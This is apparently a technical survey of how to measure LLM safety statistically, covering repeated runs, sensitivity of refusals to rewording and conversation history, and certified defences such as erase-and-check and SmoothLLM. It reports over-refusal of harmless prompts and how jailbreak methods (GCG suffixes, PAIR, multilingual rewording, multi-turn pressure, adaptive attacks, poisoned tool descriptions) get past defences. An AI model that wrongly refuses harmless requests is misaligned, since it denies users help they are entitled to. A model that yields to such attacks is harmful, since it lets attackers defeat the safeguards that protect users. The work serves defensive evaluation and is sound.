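The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
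| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the quiz model's failure probability on a question is below 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n runs without a failure. The rule assumes that the judge catches every violation. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the bound on the true rate rises to about 3.75/n.

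### More prompts or more runs per prompt

These formulas require independent runs. Ten prompts run 100 times each produce 1,000 responses, but those responses are much weaker evidence about other prompts than single responses to 1,000 different prompts would be. Suppose a model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. A test of ten randomly chosen prompts would miss the problem 82% of the time, no matter how often it repeated each one. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would almost certainly find it, even if it ran each one only once.

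Statisticians describe runs of the same prompt as a cluster. If a test uses m prompts with r runs each, the variance of the average failure rate is

B/m + W/(mr).

B is the variance of the failure probability p between prompts, and W is the average across prompts of the within-prompt variance, p(1 − p). More runs per prompt reduce only the term containing W, while more prompts reduce both terms.

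Suppose half of all prompts fail 40% of the time and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is 20%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.12. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 responses.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | True standard error | Standard error if the tester ignores clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points | 1.3 points |

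Ignoring the clusters in the last row makes the test look five times as precise as it is. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole clusters instead of single responses when it calculates an interval. Prompts can also form clusters, for example when several questions concern the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that standard errors on two popular benchmarks could be more than three times as large when they accounted for clusters.

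Monteuuis and colleagues calculated their intervals as if each combination of prompt and attack seed were independent. If they used ten prompts with five seeds each, a success rate of 80% would have a 95% interval of about 67% to 89% even on that assumption. The true uncertainty is probably larger because each group of five seeds shares a prompt.

Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, since a single run of a prompt leaves nothing to compare it with. Two runs of each prompt are enough for a rough division of the variance. Two runs of a prompt give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of prompts whose results differ estimates W. In the example above, the results would differ on about 24% of prompts, which gives the correct W of 0.12.

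*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot test with two or three runs per task, after which most testers should use the rest of their budget for new tasks. That advice comes from programming tests, but the formula supports it for any average failure rate, provided that a new prompt takes no more time or money than another run of an old one. This may not hold for attacks, because a tester might need hours to write a good attack and only seconds to repeat it.

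Others adjust the number of runs for each task. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreements between repeated runs to calculate narrower intervals. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 responses per model configuration, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives more runs to tasks with more variable results. In the ideal allocation, the number of runs is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), so a prompt with p = 0.5 gets about 3.6 times as many runs as one with p = 0.02. Since p is unknown, the method first estimates it from a few runs.

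Giving more runs to prompts whose results vary in a small pilot is efficient for estimating an average but risky for finding rare failures. A prompt that fails once in 100 runs will usually show no failures in the pilot, so it will look stable and get few further runs. A security tester should therefore set a minimum number of runs for the prompts where a failure would do the most harm.

### Proving that a flaw exists

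Much red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, does not need these statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that it can serve as an "existence proof". If someone gets the quiz model to read out its answer sheet, and a person confirms that the answers are correct, the company knows that the flaw exists and can start to fix it without a confidence interval. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests are cheap and quick, and can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. They cite a study that used only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates.

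A single confirmed failure does not show that one model is safer than another, or how often users will encounter the problem. It also does little to help the company decide whether a repair has worked. If an attack succeeded in 1% of runs before the repair, 100 clean runs afterwards would occur 37% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. The company would need about 300 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

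## Stability when the wording or the conversation changes

To measure stability, a tester changes the form of a prompt, keeps the request the same, and checks whether the failure probability p changes.

### Changes that keep the request the same

A change preserves meaning if the user is still asking for the same thing, so the right decision stays the same. Researchers have tested five main kinds of these changes.

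| Kind of change | What a player might send the quiz model |
|---|---|
| None | What is the answer to question seven? |
| Formatting | QUESTION 7 – ANSWER: |
| Typing errors | Waht is the anser to question seven? |
| Paraphrase | Please tell me the answer to the seventh question. |
| Translation | Quelle est la réponse à la question sept ? |
| Preceding conversation | The original question, after some chat about the rules |

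Paraphrases are harder to classify than typing errors, because small losses of detail add up. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, used GPT-4o to reword text at three levels. The first changed only the phrasing, the second dropped conditions such as the word "legally", and the third kept little more than the general aim. A model could reasonably help someone do something legally but refuse when that word is missing, so a changed decision at the second level may not be a fault.

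Messing treats prompts as variants of one another only if they have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. Under this rule, adding "reply in one word" to a question creates a different test.

Researchers check in several ways that rewording a prompt hasn't changed its meaning. A program can compare the letters in the two versions, but adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while changing very few letters. People can also read both versions and compare their meaning. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues had a model write 100 paraphrases of each item in a personality questionnaire, and two of the researchers then checked and improved them. Reading thousands of prompts takes too long, so other researchers ask a model to judge whether the meaning is the same, but the model's mistakes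 then affect the results.

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, tested how a model's refusals change when a prompt's meaning is changed and then restored. They wrote 108 matched sets of prompts for an open model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B. Each set expressed a harmful claim, such as a stereotype, as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by an affirmation. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by an affirmation.

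The relevant comparison for stability is between the statement and the reaffirmed question, which make the same claim. The fall from 29.6% to 8.3% is not evidence of instability, because asking whether a stereotype is true does not assert it. In 13 sets, the model refused only the statement. None of its valid responses to the plain question in those sets endorsed the original claim, but all 13 of its responses to the reaffirmed question did, even though the model had refused the same claim as a statement.

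### Four measures on one small test

Suppose a tester asks the quiz model for four answers, words each request in four ways, and runs every version ten times. The table shows how many of the ten runs revealed the answer.

| Question | Original | Typing errors | Paraphrase | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Failure rate over all questions | 10% | 15% | 30% | 25% |

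The range across variants is the highest failure rate minus the lowest, which is 20 percentage points here.

The worst case over the set can be the worst single wording, which is the paraphrase at 30%, or the worst wording chosen separately for each question. The highest rates for the four questions are 0%, 80%, 60% and 40%, which average 45%. This average better describes the risk from a player who knows which wording works best for each question.

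The Princeton robustness score uses the ratio to the baseline, which is the result after the change divided by the original result. The model kept to its rule in 90% of runs with the original wording and 70% with the paraphrase, a ratio of 0.78, while its failure rate tripled from 10% to 30%. When failures are rare, even a large relative increase in them barely lowers the ratio of passes. If the failure rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio would still be 0.99.

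A request flips between variants when the decision depends on the wording. If the tester takes the more common decision in each cell of the table, two of the four questions (2 and 3) flip, or 50%.

A model's accuracy can vary little between prompts even when many of its answers change. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) asked open models the same questions with ten different instructions. Mistral Large's accuracy on maths problems varied by about 3 points, but only 69.7% of the pairs of answers it gave to the same problem matched. Accuracy stays the same when a model replaces one wrong answer with another.

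### Separating the wording from run-to-run noise

Question 3 flips in the example, but the coin model, which has the same p for every wording, would often give results like 4, 6, 4 and 6 out of 10. Question 4 doesn't flip, because refusal was the more common decision for every wording, but the language model answered it in four of the French runs and none of the other 30, which would rarely happen by chance.

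Running every variant several times allows the tester to separate the two effects. Let m be the measured failure rate for one wording and r the number of runs. Even if the wording makes no difference, chance adds an amount to the variance between the measured rates, and the tester can estimate that amount by averaging

m(1 − m) / (r − 1)

over the wordings. Whatever variance remains after subtracting it is the estimated effect of the wording.

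| Question | Variance between the four rates | Expected from noise | Left for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.004 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.027 | None |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

The calculation is impossible with one run per wording, because r − 1 is then zero. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides variance into item difficulty, wording effects and run-to-run noise. Its main analysis merges the last two, so the paper treats its figure for wording as an upper bound.

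A design that needs fewer responses measures noise on only one wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran the standard wording of each question under ten seeds, then ran 30 wordings at temperature zero. This takes 40 responses per question, while ten runs of all 30 wordings would take 300. But it assumes that the noise on one wording is typical of the rest. In the quiz example, ten runs of the original wording of question 2 would show no noise, even though results on the paraphrase vary, with eight failures in ten runs.

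### From formatting errors to newer models

Concern about models' sensitivity to wording began with ordinary tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises the early results. Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model performed best.

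Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of this apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring methods that reject correct answers in unexpected words. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. If a new instruction leads a model to write "the River Nile" where the scoring program accepts only "Nile", a correct answer is marked wrong and the score falls. They conclude that modern models are more robust to changes of template than researchers had believed.

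Larger models also tend to be less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models by how much small changes to a prompt alter the way its parts combine to produce the model's output score. Sensitivity was lower in larger models and in those with supervised fine-tuning, and worked examples in the prompt also reduced it. In the questionnaire study by Tosato and colleagues, larger models gave less variable answers, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The study covered self-descriptions, so it does not show how the same models handle harmful requests.

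Refusals may still be sensitive to wording when the right decision is unclear. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on five paraphrases each of dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. On average, the responses were safe for all five paraphrases in 53.2% of sets, unsafe for all five in 21.4%, and mixed in the remaining 25.4%. The study suggests that for some models, including GPT-5.4, such requests lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, so a small change in wording can change whether the response is safe.

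### Five wordings of 370 harmful requests

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of how wording affects models' responses to clearly harmful requests. It used 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. Each request appeared in the original English and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

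Every model received the same versions of each request, all prepared in advance. Earlier studies often had the model under test reword the requests, which confounds how readily it rewords a request with how readily it complies with one. Translation software produced the paraphrases by translating each request into another language and back. Only the indirect questions came from a language model.

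The researchers sent all 1,850 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no models in the test, judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained useful harmful content. A person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on harmful content with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only slightly lower for responses to Chinese and mixed-language prompts than for responses to English ones. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the first on 95.2% of 250 responses.

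Claude also judged whether each rewording kept the original intent. It rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as doing so, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Some of the apparent safety of indirect questions therefore comes from requests that became milder when reworded.

No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four rewordings with the original on each of the five models, and six of the 20 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five were reductions in harmful content, and the sixth was an increase for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%. Many comparisons involved few changed decisions, so the test could have missed moderate effects.

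The results look different when a request counts as unsafe if any of its five forms produced harmful content:

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | Any of the five forms | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
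| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

An average can mislead, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show. Each rewording drew harmful content from the model less often than the original wording did. But different rewordings worked on different requests, so the share of requests that drew harmful content in at least one wording was almost double the share that did so in the original.

More attempts can only raise that share, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether the wording was responsible. They sent the original prompts five times each to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Almost all of DeepSeek's repeated responses differed in their text, but none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe on either model. For those two models, this is good evidence that the extra failures came from the wording. They did not run the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap, so some of its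 13% could be noise.

Their other statistical arguments are weaker. They stress that, on all five models, the share of requests that fail in at least one of the five forms exceeds the share that fail in the worst single form, with confidence intervals for the difference that exclude zero. That difference can never be negative, and one request that fails only in another form makes it positive, so only its size is informative. They also argue that five independent draws would have produced failures on 26% to 58% of requests, well above the observed 12% to 28%. But repeated runs of identical prompts would also produce failures on fewer requests than that, because some requests fail much more often than others.

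The finding held under two checks. When the researchers excluded rewordings that had lost the original intent, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. When they excluded the indirect questions, the share for any form still exceeded the share for the original wording on every model. However, the other three rewordings all relied on the same translation software, so they are less varied than they appear, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025.

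Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Between 6% and 18% of 250 safe prompts received an answer in their original wording but a refusal in at least one other. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures when small changes to a harmless request turn acceptance into refusal. Together, the two effects suggest that wording shifts decisions in both directions, and that a company cannot fix the problem just by making a model refuse more.

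On average, testing one form chosen at random found 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and testing three found 85%. Testing all five finds 100% by definition, so these figures do not show how many more failures a sixth form would have found.

### Requests chosen because a model refused them

To find out whether rewording weakens refusals, a tester might collect prompts that a model has refused, reword them and send them again. This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. When people choose cases for their extreme results, luck has usually contributed to those results, so the next measurements tend to be less extreme.

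Suppose the quiz model always refuses 500 of 1,000 prompts and refuses the other 500 half the time. If a tester sends each prompt once, the model refuses about 750. If the tester then sends those 750 again unchanged, the model refuses all of the first 500 and about 125 of the rest, so the refusal rate on these prompts falls from 100% to 83%. A tester who had reworded the prompts before resending them would probably have attributed this drop to the rewording.

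Xu and colleagues selected 300 requests for which a commercial image generator, gpt-image-2, had failed to return an image. When they sent the same requests again, it returned images for 16.3% of them. When they sent reworded versions, it returned images for 43.3%, so the rewording accounts for about 27 percentage points, and the rest would have appeared without it.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used a calculation to account for this effect. Jordan rewrote 265 requests that models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then counted how many of the new versions the models answered in all four new runs. The rewriting changed what was being requested, so the study did not test stability, but the same calculation could be used in one that does.

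The estimate starts from each request's record and assumes that every refusal rate was equally likely beforehand. A request that the model refused once in four runs has a 28% chance of being answered in all of the next four, even if the request is unchanged. The chance is 12% after two refusals and 4% after three. Adding up such chances over all the requests gives an expected total of about 29 that would be answered all four times. The actual number was 263, so regression to the mean explains very little of that result.

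Regression to the mean can also raise the refusal rate, depending on which results the tester selected for. Jordan drew these requests from a pool in which models refused most requests every time, and kept only those they answered at least once. The models answered these requests in 42% of the selection runs but in only 23% of fresh runs.

The same bias affects the worst case over a set of wordings. If the quiz model reveals an answer half the time under each of the four wordings, the highest of the four rates, each measured over ten runs, will average about 66%. To correct for this, the tester can find the worst wording in one set of runs and measure its failure rate in another. The simplest protection when comparing wordings is to rerun the original alongside the new versions.

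### When the conversation changes

An earlier exchange can change whether a model complies with the same request. In August 2026, Jordan tested this on nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using requests for a critical opinion about a type of institution. When the user first asked a harmless factual question, compliance with the later request fell on all nine models, by about 18 points on average. When the model had first refused a larger request, compliance rose on four models and fell on three.

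Neither pattern carried over to requests from public benchmarks, where the harmless question made little difference, so the results do not give a general rule about which conversations make models more compliant. They show that a test with no preceding conversation can overestimate or underestimate how compliant a model will be later in a conversation.

In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) used a model to add urgency, distress, moral uncertainty, deception or a conflict of interest to ordinary prompts. They added another source of pressure in each later round. They scored every response for toxic language, unsafe advice and failure to refuse when the model should have, and defined drift as the distance between one round's scores and the next round's.

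In tests on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, they report large differences between the models and a decline over successive rounds that a single-round test would miss. Two features of the method limit what these results show about stability. First, drift measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the score for unsafe advice rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the other scores stay the same, drift is 0.3, and it is also 0.3 if the score then falls back to 0.1. Second, the added pressure can change the request itself. One of their examples takes a question about settling a workplace dispute fairly and adds a five-minute deadline, a close friend among the parties and a manager who expects support for that friend, which might well change what good advice would be.

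*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) kept the harmful aim fixed. Three open models gave mostly safe responses on the first turn, but as the conversations continued, the rate of safe responses fell to as low as 15%. The study covers only two harmful aims and describes its results as a proof of concept.

### The turn on which a model first fails

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as a relapse, can describe when a conversation first goes wrong. The hazard at turn t, written h_t, is the chance of a first failure at that turn among conversations that have had none so far. The chance of getting past turn t without a failure is then

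S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t).

Suppose 100 players each try to talk the quiz model into revealing an answer. Eighteen give up after one failed turn, and 22 more give up after two.

| Turn | Conversations with no failure so far | First failures | Hazard | Chance of no failure by the end of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 88% |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 71% |

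Only 20 of the 100 players succeeded, but an estimated 29% would have done so within three turns if nobody had given up. Statisticians call the unfinished conversations censored. The estimate assumes that the players who left would have done as well as those who stayed, which is doubtful if people tend to leave when they make no progress.

Censoring also occurs when a tester limits the number of turns. Of the attacks analysed in *PsychoPass* (2026), 69.6% succeeded within a limit of eight turns, and those took 3.3 turns on average. That average leaves out the 30% that had not succeeded by the eighth turn, so it understates how long an attack usually takes.

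The hazard, which is the chance that a model fails at a given turn if it hasn't already failed, helps show whether a conversation weakens the model or just gives an attacker more attempts. If the hazard stays constant, failures accumulate only because there are more turns, as they do when a tester reruns one prompt. A rising hazard is evidence that the model's responses or the attacker's skill has changed. This evidence is fairly strong because the conversations that are easiest to break fail first, which by itself would lower the hazard in later turns.

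*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this method to models that answer a question correctly and then face adversarial follow-up prompts. It estimates how the risk of a wrong answer at each turn depends on the model, the subject, the difficulty and how far the conversation has drifted from its start. The study covers wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but a tester could use the same analysis for refusals. Regression to the mean also applies here. The study kept only conversations that began with a correct answer, so some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, and a few would have changed even under neutral follow-ups. A control group with neutral follow-ups would show how many.

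### Random rewordings and an attacker's rewordings

A tester who draws rewordings at random from a collection can estimate the average failure rate over that collection. A company that wants to know what its customers will experience could build the collection from its own records, so that common typing errors count for more than rare mixtures of languages. Zhou and colleagues point out that their five forms are not a sample from any such collection, so their results describe only those forms.

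An attacker looks for the wording with the highest failure rate, p. Suppose one wording in 1,000 makes the quiz model reveal an answer every time, and the rest never do. The average failure rate is 0.1%, and a tester who tries five random wordings has a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance, and can then reuse the wording that works. The highest failure rate a tester finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every permitted change.

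## Mathematical guarantees against small changes to the input

The question "What is the answer to question seven?" has 37 characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 3,663 ways to replace exactly one character and about four quadrillion ways to replace exactly five. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of these variants. A proof can cover them all without anyone running them, because it follows from how the system works.

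### Edit distance and certificates

A proof of this kind has to state exactly which changes it covers. Researchers often use edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They may count edits in characters or tokens. "Seven" and "eleven" are two characters apart, since you can replace the "s" with an "l" and add an "e" at the front. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines the edit-distance ball of radius r around a text as the set of all texts within r edits of it. Hamming distance counts only substitutions, between texts of the same length.

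A certificate is a proof that a system makes the same decision on a given input and on every other input within a stated distance of it. A decision without a certificate may still be stable, but nobody has proved that it is.

Certificates for text often cover very few edits. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), one program that sorts news articles by topic chose the right topic for 74.8% of articles. The proof covered every possible single edit for 38.8% of articles, and every possible pair of edits for only 13.9%. Sorting articles is also far simpler than answering open-ended requests. Two defences from 2023 add a procedure around the language model instead of analysing the model itself.

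### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defense against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt. The method uses a safety filter, a separate program that labels a text as harmful or safe.

Suppose a player asks for answer seven and adds three nonsense tokens that would make the quiz model comply. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to a limit of d tokens removed. If d is at least three, one of these versions is the plain question without the nonsense. The system refuses if the filter flags any version.

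If the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end, one of the shortened versions must be the original prompt. So if the filter flags the original, the system will refuse the longer prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

The guarantee covers only harmful prompts that the filter flags when they have not been altered. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, so the guarantee covers only that 92%. A smaller classifier they trained for the task flagged all 120 prompts in its test set. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with the classifier missing about 2.5% of similar prompts. The guarantee also covers only insertions, so it does not apply if an attacker replaces even one word of the original request.

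Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. AdvBench prompts average about 16 tokens. If an attacker adds 20, the filter may have to read this many versions:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 530 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 55 billion |

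With the faster filter, checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

More checks also mean more wrongly refused requests. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, it will refuse about 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 41% after 530. Even a perfect filter can cause a wrong refusal, because shortening a prompt can change its meaning. For example, a player who has already guessed might legitimately ask, "What is the answer to question seven, now that I have guessed?", but removing the ending turns this into the forbidden question.

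### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weakness in GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt. Some kinds of random change to 10% of the string's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each incoming prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each one. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as safe or harmful. The system then returns an answer chosen at random from the majority group. The random changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the system has no information about which part, if any, an attacker added.

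The guarantee depends on an assumption that Robey and colleagues call k-instability. An attack string is k-unstable if it works when fewer than k of its characters change and fails whenever k or more do. The chance that a copy is safe is then the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the string. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the system changes 24 at random. On average, 10 of the changes land in the string. If k is 6, the chance that a copy is safe is 97.8%.

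SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than that of erase-and-check, which covers every added string up to a certain length. SmoothLLM's formula covers only strings that satisfy its assumption, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

### The majority calculation

Let α be the chance that the answer to one altered copy is safe, and suppose the copies are independent. Any particular sequence of N answers with t safe ones has a probability of α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), and there are C(N, t) such sequences. The chance of exactly t safe answers is therefore

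C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t).

Adding this up over every t greater than N/2 gives the chance of a safe majority. With 11 copies, a majority needs at least six. If α is 0.8, the chances are:

| Safe answers out of 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3.9% | 11.1% | 22.1% | 29.5% | 23.6% | 8.6% | 98.8% |

Voting therefore raises the chance of a safe result from 80% to 98.8%. But it lowers the chance when α is below one half. If each copy is safe 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 copies gives a safe result only 25% of the time.

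Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a simpler condition for any defence of this type. The majority is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if α is at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

For 11 copies and a target of 95%, α must be at least 0.87. This threshold is stricter than necessary, since the exact calculation gives 98.8% when α is 0.8. A defender still needs evidence or an assumption that α is high enough for a real attack.

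The calculation also fails if an attack tends to succeed or fail on all copies together. Suppose 80% of attack strings fail in every copy and the other 20% succeed in every copy. The average α is still 0.8, but the majority is safe only 80% of the time, and extra copies don't help. A judge's systematic errors have a similar effect.

### Replacing the all-or-nothing assumption

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested k-instability on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models from 2023. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of changes and levelled off above zero, rather than dropping suddenly after a certain number. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted rate after k changes was 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, or about 4% after six changes. Success fell more slowly for PAIR, an attack in which a second model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary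 language.

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. The chance that a copy is safe is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that k or more changes land in the attack string. With their example values of k = 6 and ε = 0.05, a copy of the 240-character prompt above is safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. They recommend ten copies for a target of 95%, and with ten copies the formula gives well over 99.9%.

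The new assumption is more realistic, but that last figure is still too optimistic. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from success rates averaged over many attack strings, but the formula requires a value that holds for the particular string. An average of 5% could include one string in 20 that survives in every altered copy, and voting would never stop that string. Testing each string on many copies would reveal such cases.

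Voting can also provide a certificate without any assumption about the attack. Suppose a system repeatedly shows a model four random tokens from a 20-token prompt, hides the rest, and takes the majority decision. If an attacker replaces two tokens, both are hidden in 63% of the votes, so the attacker can influence at most 37%. If the model refuses in 90% of votes on the original prompt, it must still refuse in at least 53% after any two tokens are replaced. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies this idea, known as random ablation, to jailbreaks. Its weakness is that four tokens out of 20 may not reveal what the user is asking for.

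The system must also estimate the share of refusals from a limited number of votes. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies for its 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above one half. In the ablation example, the true share must be above 87%, and 27 unanimous votes are needed to establish that.

### Certificates for agents

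An agent chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions, which an attacker may have written. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) presents a method that bounds, with high confidence, how often an agent's choice meets a stated requirement. When the researchers inserted useless tools with labels such as "official", the upper bound on this rate was 20%. The bound applies to tools drawn from a stated distribution, so it is closer to a confidence interval than to a proof about every possible description. The paper defends using a distribution by arguing that a guarantee over arbitrary text would reveal little about the risk in actual use.

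*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) measures the size of an attack by the number of corrupted training examples instead of edits to a prompt. It divides the training data into 500 parts and chooses which tool to call by a vote among the results from the separate parts. One corrupted example can affect only one part, so overturning a unanimous vote takes about 250 corrupted examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the decision. But this guarantee is of little use when the decision is wrong, and the system called the correct tool only 67% of the time.

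### Paraphrases and adaptive attacks

Edit distance measures spelling, not meaning. "What is the answer to question seven?" is two edits away from "What is the answer to question eleven?" but more than 20 away from "Please tell me the answer to the seventh question." A radius large enough to include the paraphrase would also include a vast number of unrelated texts. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies text classifiers against edits, calls edit distance only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

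Some methods come closer to covering paraphrases. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies decisions against synonym substitution. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers a fixed list of rewordings declared in advance, but no such list can include every way to ask a question. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) takes a vote over the model's responses to reworded copies of the prompt instead of misspelt ones. This can disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording, but a persuasive request may stay just as persuasive when it is paraphrased well.

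Pratap and colleagues tested these limits with 100 publicly available jailbreaks, mostly fluent text, on six open models. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. These results are consistent with both proofs, since such attacks have no short string to delete or damage. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so the comparison depends mainly on the other two.

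They also report that defences sometimes made models less safe, but this finding is less convincing. With erase-and-check, the attack success rate on one DeepSeek model rose from 0% to 11%. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it cannot have caused the rise, which was probably due to run-to-run variation or a difference between the two tests. The same might explain the increase from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4 with SmoothLLM.

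Those attacks were not designed to defeat these defences. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and tries to defeat it. Robey and colleagues found that a version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM did no better than the ordinary one. Lin and colleagues adapted PAIR, and its success rate against SmoothLLM rose by 2 to 8 percentage points on four models, reaching 60% on Vicuna. Against erase-and-check, it rose by at most 6 points and never exceeded 12%. This good result for erase-and-check reflects how well the filter recognised these prompts, because the certificate doesn't cover prompts that the attacker has rewritten. Each test used only one adapted attack, and a better one might succeed much more often, as it did in CAISI's hijacking tests.

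### What the defences cost

SmoothLLM runs the model once for every copy of the prompt. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker needs far more computation than the defender, because GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one string while the defence uses at most about 20 per prompt. But an attacker can reuse a string, and the defender must also run the extra copies for every harmless prompt. With ten copies, the defender makes nine extra runs per prompt, which add up to more than the attacker's 256,000 queries after about 28,000 prompts.

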